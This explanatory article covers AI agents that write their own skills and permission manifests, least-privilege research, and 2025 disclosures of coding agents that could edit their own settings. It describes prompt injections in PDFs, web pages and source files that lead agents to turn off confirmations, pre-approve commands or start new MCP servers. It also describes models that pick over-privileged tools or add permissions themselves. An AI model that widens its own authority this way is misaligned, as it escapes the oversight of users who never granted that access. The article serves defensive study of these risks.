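# AI agents that write their own tools and permission manifests

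## How an agent writes something that later runs

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. The model requests an action, such as reading a file or running a program. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which picks the next action. Some agents can also write their own tools. They save a procedure, a script or a settings entry to disk during one task, then load it and act on it in a later session. By 2026 this was a routine feature of products that anyone can download.

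An agent that saves its method for a recurring task doesn't have to work it out again each time. But the text it saves may run days later with access to files, accounts and the network, perhaps without anyone having read it. Most security questions about such agents are about how much authority the saved file has when it runs and who, if anyone, granted that authority.

### The parts around the model

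The harness is the software that runs a model's tool calls and enforces its permissions. A language model only produces text, so whatever an agent does to a computer, it does through the harness. The harness reads a settings file to decide which tools, commands and servers to allow. In Hermes Agent, an open-source personal agent from Nous Research, one line of that file determines whether the agent may save new skills without asking, according to the manual page *Skills System*. A settings file can also set up a hook, a command that the harness runs automatically at a set event, such as the start of every session, so neither the user nor the model has to choose to run it.

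A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that dates from November 2024. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, explain the problem behind the protocol: connecting M applications to N tools could take up to M × N separate integrations, whereas with a shared protocol any compliant application can use any compliant server. Such a server may run on the user's own machine with the user's own access. A plugin is an installable package that adds skills, tools or other extensions to a harness. (The ChatGPT Plugins of 2023 and 2024 were a different thing, remote services that ran no code on the user's machine.)

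Researchers use "skill" more loosely. Li (2026) surveyed 124 papers in *Dynamic Agent Skills* and found at least six meanings, including program code, written lessons and small add-ons to a model's weights. The folder of instructions is the relevant meaning for today's products.

For example, an agent might file invoices for a small firm. The user forwards each invoice as a PDF, and the agent reads the supplier, date and total, saves the PDF in a folder and adds a line to a ledger spreadsheet. After doing this a few times, it writes itself a skill called "invoice-filing". The skill needs access only to that folder and ledger, not to the firm's email account, its other folders or the internet.

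Prompt injection occurs when an agent follows text in material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. For example, a supplier's PDF might contain a sentence addressed to software rather than to the accounts department, and the agent might obey it. Programmers can prevent a similar weakness in databases with prepared statements, which keep commands and data apart. The software company Red Hat notes in a March 2026 security guide that no comparable control exists for the prompts of language models.

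One common protection is a sandbox, a closed-off environment such as a container or virtual machine, where a program can reach only the files and connections it is allowed to use. Whether a skill runs in one depends on the harness. Li and colleagues point out that the same skill file runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API but with the user's full privileges under Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code has since added isolation modes that users can turn on.

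The other is an approval prompt, which the harness shows the user before carrying out a risky action. The harness then waits for the user to allow or refuse the action. The invoice agent might trigger a prompt the first time it tries to change the ledger.

### What a skill file contains

Anthropic introduced the common format, Agent Skills, in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. Several dozen products have adopted it, among them Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires very little: a folder with a file named SKILL.md in it. The top of the file is a header of named fields, written in YAML, a plain notation for names and values. Below the header comes a body of instructions in Markdown, which is ordinary text with light formatting. The invoice skill could look like this:

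```
---
name: invoice-filing
description: Files supplier invoices. Use when the user forwards
  an invoice or asks to record one.
compatibility: Requires Python 3
---
# Invoice filing

1. Read the supplier, date, invoice number and total from the PDF.
2. If the number is already in the ledger, stop and ask the user.
3. Save the PDF in the Invoices folder.
4. Run scripts/add_row.py to add one line to the ledger.
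```

Only the name and description are required. The name must match the folder's name, and the description covers what the skill does and when to use it, in up to 1,024 characters. Optional fields cover the license, the software the skill requires, free-form metadata, and a list of pre-approved tools, which is still experimental. The body has no required format. Besides SKILL.md, the folder may hold scripts, reference documents, and assets such as templates.

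The model reads the body and decides how to act on it, while an interpreter such as Python runs a script exactly as written. Li and colleagues observe that when an agent runs a bundled script, the script's output enters the context window (the text the model can see), but its source code never does. An agent can therefore write the ledger script in one session and run it in a hundred later ones without reading it again.

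Harnesses load skills in stages to save space. At startup the model receives only each installed skill's name and description, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the model judges that a description fits the task, it loads the skill's whole body (the recommended limit in Agent Skills is 5,000 tokens) and opens the other files only as it needs them. The description an agent writes for its own skill therefore largely determines which later sessions load that skill in full.

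### From Minecraft to a product feature

Agents wrote tools for themselves well before this format existed. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an agent that plays Minecraft by writing programs. The language model GPT-4 proposed a task and wrote code for it, the game ran the code, and any errors went back to the model for another attempt. A second instance of GPT-4 then judged whether the code had achieved the task. If it had, the agent saved the program in a skill library. If the agent was still stuck after four rounds, it moved on to another task. For each new task, the agent retrieved the five most relevant programs from the library, so later skills could build on earlier ones.

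In a fresh game world, Voyager needed an average of 19 rounds of prompting to make a diamond pickaxe with the library and 36 without it. Wang and colleagues also gave the library to AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent that had failed all twelve of its attempts at four unfamiliar tasks. With Voyager's programs, it succeeded in four of twelve. The sample is small, with three attempts per task, but the results indicate that a tool written by one agent can be useful to another.

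*CREATOR* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2023), from the same month, applied the idea to mathematics. Its system had ChatGPT write a general tool for a type of problem, decide how to apply it to the problem at hand, run the code, and correct the tool or the decision if the code returned an error. The system reached 59.7% accuracy on a set of competition problems, compared with 53.9% when ChatGPT wrote a one-off program with the same chance to correct errors, and 43.0% when it relied on an existing calculation service.

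Alita, an agent from 2025, built tools with much wider reach than a Minecraft program, which acts on a game, or a mathematics tool, which returns a number. According to *MCP-Zero* (2025), when Alita lacks a tool, it searches the web for code, copies repositories from the code-hosting site GitHub, sets up an environment and runs the result. It packages its tools as MCP servers so it can reuse them. Alita answered 75.15% of questions correctly at the first attempt on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, according to the score cited in *Phronix* (2026).

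*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this history as a move from tool users to tool makers, and warns that freely generated code may contain exploitable flaws. Research has since grown quickly. Of the 124 papers in Li's survey, two date from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026. The survey doesn't cover every paper, so the exact ratio means little, but the growth is clear. *Phronix* is a recent example. Its agent reviews complete runs, turns the fixed procedures it learned into executable tools, and keeps the parts that call for judgment as skills.

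### One skill from first task to reuse

Hermes Agent, which launched in February 2026 according to the overview *Hermes Agent (Nous Research)*, does this routinely. Nous Research's front page for the product, *Hermes Agent*, advertises a learning loop in which the agent creates skills from experience and improves them as it uses them. The manual is detailed enough to follow the invoice skill through the whole cycle.

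The cycle starts when the agent finishes a task. Standing instructions in Hermes ask the agent to record any non-trivial workflow for reuse. In practice, it does so after it has worked out a procedure with several steps, found a way past errors and dead ends, or received a correction from the user. If the invoice agent entered the same bill twice and the user told it to check the invoice number first, that correction is the sort of thing it would record. The user can also request a skill with the "/learn" command and point the agent to a folder, a web page or the conversation they have just had. One example in the manual is a short note on how to file an expense.

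To write the skill, the agent calls a tool named "skill_manage", which offers five actions:

| Action | Effect | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| create | Writes a new skill | The agent saves the first version of invoice-filing |
| patch | Changes a passage, or replaces all of SKILL.md | The agent adds the check for duplicate numbers |
| write_file | Adds or updates a supporting file | The agent saves the script that adds a ledger line |
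| remove_file | Removes a supporting file | The agent drops a script it no longer needs |
| delete | Removes the whole skill | The agent clears the skill after the firm changes its system |

By default, these writes take effect immediately, though a setting can hold each one for approval. A built-in style checker warns about skills that are too long or badly organized but never blocks a write.

Nous Research wants a skill to state a general rule with a brief reason and to leave out dates, quoted chat and the story of what went wrong. This keeps the instructions tidy, but someone who opens the invoice skill a month later will see the rule about duplicate numbers without learning which invoice, or whose remark, prompted it.

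The new skill goes into the same folder on the user's machine as the skills that ship with Hermes and those the user has installed from online collections. The agent can edit or delete any skill in this folder, except that it can't delete skills the user has pinned. If the user has connected a folder shared by a team, and the Hermes process has permission to write to it, the agent can change the team's skills too.

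In a later session, the user forwards a PDF, and the model matches it to the description of invoice-filing, loads the body and runs the script. The user can also call the skill by name. A scheduled job can load it too, in which case the script may run with no user present.

The skill also keeps changing after its first use. About every ten turns, a copy of the agent reviews recent work in the background and saves what it learned. According to Nous Research's *Curator*, the manual page on maintenance, this review may rewrite any skill it learns from, including ones the user wrote by hand or installed from elsewhere, but it may archive only skills that Hermes has marked for automatic management. A separate maintenance program archives marked skills after 30 days without use by default, though the manual page still gives 90 days further down, as does CodeCut's *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own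 Skills*, an outside trial of the feature. Archiving moves the skill's folder out of use but keeps its contents, so the user can restore it.

Hermes also keeps an audit log of changes to skills. Each entry records whether the user, the agent or the background process made the change. It also stores a content hash (a short value that changes if the file does) for each file before and after. The user can reverse a single change from this log. If Hermes fails to write an entry, the change still goes through.

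### Writing a skill and installing one

The invoice skill is a self-authored artifact, meaning a skill, plugin, script or settings entry written by the agent that will later use it. "Agent" here means the installation, with its files and settings, rather than one model, because a model that did not help write the script may later run it. The user may switch models between Monday and Friday, and Hermes allows a cheaper model to do some of the maintenance.

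Unlike a skill the agent writes itself, a skill from an online collection is written by a stranger, and the user decides whether to install it. Hermes first quarantines the files and scans them for signs of danger. It records the source address, a content hash and the scanner's findings, and it refuses the skill outright if the scanner rates it dangerous. These precautions guard against attacks like the one Li and colleagues report, in which a coordinated campaign in February 2026 compromised at least 1,184 skills in one large marketplace to steal credentials.

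A skill that an agent writes itself has no unknown publisher to distrust and no installation step at which the user would naturally stop and look. Whether the skill can be trusted depends on what the agent read before writing it and how well the agent judged that material. Yet later sessions load self-written and installed skills from the same folder in the same way.

Some cases fall between an agent's own work and a download. If the user points "/learn" at a web page, the agent writes the skill, but its content comes from a stranger. Alita's tools may consist largely of code that somebody else published. In Hermes, the background review may add a lesson to an installed skill, which leaves a file with two authors. Hermes then treats the skill as locally modified and stops replacing it with the publisher's updates, so the skill may miss a later fix. *MCP-Zero* proposes that agents register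 the tools they build for the community to use, which would let other agents download them.

A label that names the author is of little help in such cases. Nous Research warns against reading the "created_by" field in Hermes as a record of authorship, because it only controls whether automatic maintenance applies to the skill. Hermes treats a skill that the agent writes during a conversation as the user's, so the field does not get the value "agent". A fuller record would give the artifact's provenance, meaning who or what produced it and from which inputs. For the invoice skill, that would include the PDFs the agent had read before it wrote the instructions.

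## What a permission manifest declares and what the code can do

A permission manifest is the part of a tool's package or settings that declares which privileges the tool requests or receives. How much it protects the user depends mostly on whether another program enforces it. The invoice-filing skill, for example, needs only one folder and one ledger, but nothing in its SKILL.md file prevents its script from accessing the rest of the disk.

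Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, define a permission as an operation paired with a resource, such as writing to the ledger. Three sets of these pairs matter for a tool:

- **D**, the declared permissions: what the manifest says the tool needs.
- **G**, the granted permissions: what the user or administrator has agreed to.
- **H**, the host's own authority: everything the process that runs the tool can do, including through any saved logins within its reach.

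The tool's effective authority, E, is what it can in fact do when it runs. If the harness enforces the manifest, an action has to be in all three sets:

E = D ∩ G ∩ H

If the manifest is only descriptive, nothing checks the running code against it, and E = H.

Suppose the agent has written a manifest for an invoice-filing skill, requesting access to the Invoices folder, the ledger, the internet (to look up supplier addresses, a step nobody asked for) and the firm's online accounting service. The user has approved everything except internet access, and earlier gave the agent access to email for a different job. The skill runs under the user's computer account, which has no saved login for the accounting service.

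| Resource | In D | In G | In H | Manifest enforced | Manifest descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices folder, ledger | yes | yes | yes | reachable | reachable |
| Internet | yes | no | yes | blocked | reachable |
| Email account | no | yes | yes | blocked | reachable |
| Other folders | no | no | yes | blocked | reachable |
| Accounting service | yes | yes | no | out of reach | out of reach |

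The last column describes the usual case for skills today. They run with the full privileges of the agent that loads them, according to OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a draft list of risks from a software-security nonprofit. Those privileges can far exceed what the job requires. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa give the example of an agent connected to GitHub with an older type of access token. The token gives the agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository the user can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two read-only tools.

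Many real systems fall between the two cases, because the harness checks the model's tool calls but not what a script does once it has started. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) reviews 89 sources and argues that a system should authorize each tool call as it happens instead of trusting the agent up front. That advice is sound but incomplete. When the invoice agent runs its ledger script, the harness checks only one call, the call to Python. If the Python process has the user's full access, the script has it too, even though every check has passed. The harness has to run the script in a sandbox to close this gap, which makes H itself smaller.

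### Manifests that limit and manifests that pre-approve

Two lists of tools can look identical in a file but have different effects. A limiting manifest names the only things a tool may do, so under a strict harness, a tool whose manifest is deleted can do nothing. A pre-approving manifest names the things a tool may do without asking the user. If it is deleted, the tool can still do everything it could before, but the user sees more prompts.

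The allowed-tools header field in Agent Skills pre-approves the tools it lists. Evans (2026), in *What's the 'Matter' with Skills?*, tested the field in Claude Code for the AI security company HiddenLayer and found that a skill could use it to run commands on the user's machine without an approval prompt. The test skill also used a tool that was not on the list. Claude Code asked the user about that tool and then ran it, so the list did not limit which tools the skill could use. Other researchers had tested the field earlier and still got prompts, which suggests to Evans that the product had changed. In some cases, Claude Code still asked before a skill changed a project's settings files, despite the pre-approval.

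In the notation above, a pre-approving field adds D to G. What runs without a prompt becomes (G ∪ D) ∩ H, so each line the skill's author adds can expand this set, up to H. An enforced limiting manifest can never let a tool exceed G ∩ H.

A user who installs a downloaded skill gives, at most, weak consent to everything in the package. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "consent gap" for the mismatch between what users approve and what skills do. A self-authored skill lacks even the installation step. The agent writes the permission request and also approves it through the header field. If nobody entitled to grant those permissions has agreed to them, the agent has gained authority it was never given, which is privilege escalation.

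Evans recommends that scanners check header fields as well as instructions and scripts, and that organizations consider banning particular fields. The popular skill marketplaces Evans looked at showed a skill's name, description and body but not its other header fields, so users have to open the raw file to see them. Evans's article includes no response from Anthropic. In documentation quoted by Liu and colleagues, Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit untrusted ones thoroughly. It is unclear what counts as a trusted source when the user's own agent wrote the skill. In that case, it would be safer for the harness to treat the permission field as a request and ask the user to approve it.

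### What a scan can find

Liu and colleagues were the first to measure weaknesses in published skills on a large scale. In December 2025, about two months after the format appeared, they collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces. They dropped duplicates, skills with fewer than ten lines of instructions, skills in languages other than English, and 7,353 whose source had disappeared. They ran the remaining 31,132 through a scanner that combines fixed rules for spotting suspicious code with a language model that classifies text.

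The scanner found at least one weakness in 8,126 skills, or 26.1%. Patterns that could send private data elsewhere appeared in 13.3%, and patterns that could raise the skill's privileges appeared in 11.8%. In 5.2%, the patterns were severe enough to suggest malice. Skills with bundled scripts had 2.12 times the odds of a weakness of those with only instructions.

The privilege category includes excessive permissions along with other patterns, such as the use of administrator rights, so the scanner flagged excessive permissions in at most 11.8% of skills, or roughly 3,700. Liu and colleagues rate the pattern as low severity and treat it more as poor security practice than as a sign of attack.

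On 200 skills that people had labeled by hand, 86.7% of the scanner's alarms were correct, and it caught 82.5% of the real weaknesses. If those rates hold for the whole collection, the false alarms and the misses nearly cancel out, and the true share is about 27%. The definition of a weakness is a bigger source of doubt. It covers malicious code, careless code and code that is merely risky, and the scanner can't reliably separate them. Skills for security testing had the highest rate, 67.4%, partly because their legitimate work looks like an attack. In the other direction, marketplaces may already have removed some of the worst skills before the count. (The OWASP list attributes the same two percentages, 26.1 and 5.2, to a scanner from NVIDIA. They probably come from one measurement, so they shouldn't count as confirmation.)

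OWASP points out that a pattern-based scan can detect a download command in a script but not a plain English sentence asking the agent to do the same thing. A more basic problem is that a scanner can't determine whether a permission in a manifest is excessive, because that depends on the task and the scanner has only the file. A line of code that opens a folder looks the same whether or not the task needs that folder. The file also contains no information about H, so the scanner can't determine whether the line will run in a sandbox or with the user's full access.

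*Aletheia* (2026) describes an experiment to find out whether a coding agent needs the permissions its rule files request. The system runs a task with all of them, then runs it again from the same starting point with one permission removed, keeping the rules, model settings and budget the same. It applies the same functional tests to both results. If both pass, the agent didn't need that permission, at least for that task. A skill that runs for years may still need it later. For example, an invoice-filing skill might run for months before a supplier sends a scanned page and the agent needs a text-recognition program.

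### What a manifest should contain

OWASP's list, which had reached version 0.5 in June 2026, recommends that platforms reject any skill without a manifest covering files, network, tools and the shell (the interface through which a program runs commands on the computer). It also recommends that the harness enforce the manifest at run time and that someone compare the declarations with what the skill does in a sandbox. Under the same recommendations, each skill should have its own narrow credentials instead of sharing the agent's keys.

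The list proposes a common format for this. The core of it, filled in for the invoice skill, could look as follows:

```
permissions:
  files:
    read:  [~/Invoices, ~/ledger.xlsx]
    write: [~/Invoices, ~/ledger.xlsx]
    deny_write: [SOUL.md, MEMORY.md, AGENTS.md]
  network:
    deny: "*"
  shell: false
risk_tier: L1
```

The three files under "deny_write" hold an agent's standing instructions and memory, so a skill that changed them would influence sessions in which it never ran. OWASP calls for a list of permitted network domains with everything else blocked, because under a yes-or-no setting, a skill that needs one site can reach all of them. The risk tier runs from L0 (safe) to L3 (destructive). The full format also has fields for required programs, the latest scan, a content hash and a signature.

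Some fields are awkward to fill in for a real skill. The format calls for explicit paths without wildcards, but each invoice arrives under a new file name, so the entry has to cover the whole folder. The line "shell: false" fits poorly with a skill that runs a Python script, since a Python program can start other programs. If the enforcer only blocks the model from calling the shell tool, the line prevents very little. OWASP's own sample manifest sets shell access to false and then lists two command-line programs as requirements.

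A manifest's author fills in every field, including the risk tier. OWASP warns that a manifest can declare no network access while the script inside the skill connects to an outside server, so it wants the manifest compared with the script's behavior in a sandbox. Harnesses typically ignore fields they don't recognize, so copying an unedited skill folder from one product to another can change the skill's effective authority from D ∩ G ∩ H to H. This can easily happen because the Agent Skills standard defines no field for limiting permissions.

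### Policies written by a language model

A phone app's developer picks its permissions from a fixed set, and an analyst can check the code to see whether the app needs them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent has no such developer and no fixed program, so someone must predict the right permissions from a request in ordinary language. A saved skill is a little closer to a phone app because its script stays the same between runs, but the model still interprets the skill's instructions afresh each time.

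*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for prediction and ordinary software for enforcement. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each naming a tool and setting conditions on its inputs. For example, a rule might permit Slack messages only to Alice. The software blocks any call that no rule allows.

The model drafts the first policy from the user's request and the list of available tools, before the agent has read any outside material. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy needs to change, and it makes that decision without seeing what the call returned. If a change seems necessary, the model then reads the result and drafts a new policy. Write A(P) for the set of calls that policy P allows. A solver, which is a program that settles logical formulas, checks whether the new policy P′ satisfies

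A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, it takes effect at once. Otherwise it has to wait for approval. Once the invoice agent learns the supplier's name, it might narrow its write access to that supplier's subfolder, which needs no approval. If text in a PDF led the model to add email access, the solver would detect an expansion.

Shi and colleagues tested this on two collections of prompt injection attacks. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. The agents completed about as many of their proper tasks as before. In these runs Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The results therefore measure how well the model drafted its policies, not the guarantee about narrowing, which has no effect if every expansion goes through.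 On AgentDojo, 2.5% of attacks succeeded when the first policy was never updated, and none succeeded with a human reviewer. Only 6% of updates were expansions.

Progent can't stop an attack that stays within what the task requires. If a supplier's PDF contains a false total, the agent will enter it in the ledger with permission.

### Too wide or too narrow

A low attack rate doesn't show that a policy is tight. If the agent ignores an injected instruction, it never attempts the forbidden call, and nobody learns whether the policy would have let it through. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, get around this by putting calls to the defense directly. They take the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, and at each step of a task they offer some calls that it needs and others that it doesn't. The defense accepts or refuses each one. Their measure of excess width is

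leakage = (total weight of unneeded calls allowed) / (total weight of unneeded calls offered)

The weights range from 1, for an action such as reading the wrong file, to 27, for an irreversible action that affects money or another person. A second score, sufficiency, is the share of required calls that the defense allows. Both scores are necessary because a defense that refuses everything has no leakage but also blocks every required call.

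Sharma and colleagues scored five defenses this way, among them Progent and the automatic mode of Claude Code, and found that they left very different amounts of privilege open. Two differed by less than 0.009 in leakage, but the tighter one's task completion rate was 37 percentage points higher. Another was tight partly because it refused calls that its tasks were entitled to make. Defenses can therefore allow too much or refuse too much, and tightening a policy doesn't seem to reduce usefulness by a fixed amount. The leakage scores also changed with the model making the decisions, and even when the researchers repeated the same questions.

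Work on getting models to write better policies is at an early stage. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* introduces AuthBench, which sets a task close to writing a manifest. Given a job and a computer's files, a model must say which files the agent may read, change or run. The 120 jobs come with checks for whether the work still succeeds and whether attacks succeed. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains a model to set permissions for the helper agents it delegates to. In a single example episode, three helpers examined satellite images, survey data and a legal text for a disputed boundary. The trained model gave each helper narrower access than the untrained model did, and the job still succeeded.

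Least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the authority its task requires, doesn't always determine a single set of permissions, because a task can have several minimal sets. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. On Microsoft Graph, the company's interface to services such as email and files, 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks had several minimal sets, each authorizing operations that the others didn't. For Google the figure was 3.2%. Sorting permissions into levels doesn't settle which set to choose, because Microsoft's own scale puts a grant that reaches 355 parts of the interface on the same level as one that reaches 11.

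### Which tools models choose

A model that drafts its own manifest will presumably list the tools it would choose, and models often choose more powerful tools than they need. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 simulated scenarios, each with a task and six tools. Any of the six could complete the task alone, but three carried more privilege than necessary. In one scenario, the agent had to record an employee's new manager and could either use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database and skip the checks. The lower-privilege tools returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, on the first attempt and worked on the next.

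Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a high-privilege tool while an ordinary one remained untried. Six of the eleven models made such choices in more than 30% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to under 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The staged errors led to many of these choices, so the rates overstate how often the models would make them if every tool worked. GPT-5.2 picked a high-privilege tool as its first move in only five scenarios, after one ordinary tool had failed in 13 scenarios, and after two had failed in 35.

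One simple remedy is to tell the model how powerful each tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the 544 scenarios on eight models, adding a short note to each tool that gave its privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10. The notes lowered the over-privileged rate by up to 19.3 percentage points, while notes about response times, added as a control, had no such effect. On most models, though, the privilege notes mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool until the ordinary ones had each failed once. Adding an instruction to prefer low privilege worked better, and in the best case it raised the share of scenarios completed without any high-privilege tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

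Neither study included the newest models. FORTIS, a separate benchmark that covers the choice of skills as well as tools, tested ten more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that FORTIS also found substantial over-privilege, and more of it when requests were incomplete or stressed convenience.

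### When the agent writes its own limits

All this bears on an objection to self-authored manifests, which is that a limit written by the party it limits gives no protection. Set out in steps, the argument goes:

1. A manifest protects the user only if it forbids something harmful that the tool would otherwise do.
2. The agent that writes the tool also writes the manifest, and can declare whatever it likes.
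3. Whatever leads the agent to write a harmful tool, such as an injected instruction or a bad judgment, also leads it to declare the permissions the harm requires.
4. The manifest therefore never forbids the harmful action, and it protects nobody.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, and the first is hard to dispute. The second describes how self-authored skills work now, but a harness could be designed differently. In *MasDrift* (2026), for example, a separate agent compiles the policy from the user's original request and the tools' names and descriptions.

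Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, which is plausible when an attack comes before the agent writes the skill. Christodorescu and colleagues define the trusted part of a system as the part an attacker can't influence, and an agent that has just read a hostile PDF doesn't meet that definition. Progent's first policy is drafted before the agent reads anything from outside, but an agent writes its own skill after working through outside material.

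But the premise fails in at least two ordinary situations. First, the agent may write invoice-filing on Monday from harmless invoices and encounter a hostile one on Friday. Monday's manifest doesn't list email, so an enforcer would block an attempt to send any on Friday. Second, the script may contain a bug that makes it write to the wrong folder. The agent declared the folder it intended to use, so the enforcer would catch the write to the other one.

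There is also a reply that works even when the third premise is true. Suppose a separate program enforces the manifest and can use it only to narrow what the user has already granted. Then for every possible D,

D ∩ G ∩ H ⊆ G ∩ H

A dishonestly or carelessly written manifest can give the tool no more than G ∩ H, the permissions it would have under the same enforcer with no manifest. An accurate manifest narrows those permissions. If the manifest omits a permission the code needs, the code fails when it tries to use it.

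This seems right, but it depends more on the enforcer than on the manifest. G has to come from someone other than the agent, which rules out fields that grant approval in advance. Later versions of the manifest need the same treatment as the first, or a later prompt injection could rewrite the earlier limits. Progent's solver check would work here, as would the rule in *MasDrift* that a policy passed from one agent to another may shrink but never grow. The drawback is that the user gets a request to widen the manifest whenever the agent has drawn it too tightly, and may get used to saying yes. The enforcer and the record of G must also be out of the agent's reach, because an agent that can edit the settings file holding G can raise its own limits.

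## Raising one's own privileges by editing settings

Coding agents do much of their work by writing files, and some have been able to edit the settings that limit them. Between late June and mid-July 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported this weakness in three commercial coding tools. The vendors fixed it within weeks, but related problems have since appeared on computers with several agents or several users.

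### Four premises

Privilege escalation through a self-authored artifact happens when an agent writes a file and thereby gains authority that nobody entitled to grant it has granted. Four premises have to hold:

1. The agent can write to the file.
2. The harness takes authority from the file, meaning that its contents help decide what the agent may do.
3. A change to the file takes effect without a new decision by someone entitled to make it.
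4. Untrusted text, or the agent's own error, can shape what the agent writes.

Suppose the invoice agent's settings file gives it access to the Invoices folder and the ledger, and the file is in a folder the agent can write to. A supplier's PDF contains an instruction to add email access to the settings. If the agent complies and the harness accepts the new entry, the agent can use the firm's email, though the user never agreed to it. The same thing could happen without a hostile PDF. The agent might try to email a supplier a question, find that it can't, and add the permission itself to finish the task.

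The formula for effective authority under an enforced manifest, E = D ∩ G ∩ H, treats the granted permissions G as fixed. If the harness reads G from a file with contents f, the formula becomes

E(f) = D ∩ G(f) ∩ H

Let W be the set of versions of the file that the agent can write. If a new version takes effect without review, the authority within the agent's reach is

R = the union of E(f′) over every version f′ in W

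If W includes a version that grants everything, G no longer limits the agent, so R = D ∩ H. An agent that writes the manifests of its own tools can widen D in the same way, leaving H, the authority of the process it runs in, as the only limit. Some settings files also control whether the harness uses a sandbox, so editing them can enlarge H.

An agent can also raise its privileges by editing other files that grant permissions, such as a skill whose header pre-approves tools. But not every wider permission is an escalation. If the user asks the agent to add a second folder to its settings and the agent adds only that folder, the change was approved by someone entitled to approve it. A request like "fix whatever is blocking you" is harder to classify. It asks for a result without naming a permission, so it would be a stretch to read it as consent to email access.

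### Three disclosures from 2025

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant that works inside Microsoft's editor, VS Code. Rehberger explains in *GitHub Copilot*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, that Copilot's agent mode could create and change files in the project folder without asking. It saved each edit to disk immediately instead of holding it for review. VS Code read some of its settings from a file in that folder, and one experimental option there switched off all user confirmations, including those for running commands and browsing the web. The option was present in ordinary installations on Windows, macOS and Linux, and text planted in a source file or web page could lead the agent to turn it on.

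Rehberger reported the flaw to Microsoft on June 29, 2025. Microsoft was already tracking it and released a fix with its August security updates. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-53773 in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. Two other researchers had found it independently. Rehberger also told Microsoft about other project files the agent could change to get code to run, including the list of MCP servers.

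Amp, a coding agent built by Sourcegraph, kept its list of pre-approved commands in the user's personal settings file, outside any project. This location usually protects the list because most agents can write only inside the project folder, but Amp could write elsewhere without asking. According to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, the agent could add commands to the list and then run them without asking for approval. It could also add a new MCP server, which Amp would start at once. Sourcegraph fixed the problem within a few days of hearing about it.

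Amazon Web Services (AWS) released its coding tool Kiro on July 15, 2025, and Rehberger reported the same type of weakness that day. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* explains that Kiro could write files without approval, including two project settings files that controlled what it could run. One listed trusted commands, and a single edit could make every command trusted. The other listed MCP servers, and Kiro ran a new entry as soon as it saved the file. AWS fixed both problems by August 5, in version 0.1.42, without issuing a CVE number.

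Rehberger demonstrated all three flaws on his own machine and doesn't report any attacks on real users. His posts don't explain what the vendors changed, so it isn't clear which premise each fix removed. He advised AWS to require approval before Kiro wrote files and to move the list of trusted commands into the user's profile. Amp already kept its list there, so moving the list helps only if the agent can't write to the profile.

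### What each fix removes

Since the escalation needs all four premises, removing any one of them is enough to stop it. Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, describes the protections in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as of March 2026. Together with Rehberger's advice, they cover every premise:

| Premise | Fix that removes it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
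| The agent can write to the file | Make the file read-only for the agent | Someone has to identify every file that carries authority |
| The harness takes authority from the file | Read security settings only from a managed file that project files can't override | An administrator has to set this up for each product |
| The change takes effect without a new decision | Ask the user before the agent writes the file or the harness loads the new version | The user may not notice that an edit grants permissions |
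| Untrusted text or error can shape the edit | Train the model to refuse such edits, and filter what it reads | It works only some of the time |

A coding agent has to change project files to do its job, so removing write access altogether isn't practical. A vendor can instead protect selected files, but the selection is easy to get wrong. Copilot and Kiro, for example, each had more than one file that needed protection. Codex's sandbox makes the agent's own configuration directory read-only and leaves the rest of the project writable.

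Managed settings avoid the need for a complete list of project files. Claude Code and Codex both support them, and user and project settings cannot override them. But the strict options are off by default in both products, so an administrator has to find and configure the right ones. Kaplan warns that they are easy to get wrong.

By March 2026, both agents usually refused plainly malicious requests to rewrite their own settings. Codex had agreed to them only two minor versions earlier. Kaplan considers these refusals useful but less durable than blocking writes to the settings, because they depend on how the model interprets a request, and clever wording can change that interpretation.

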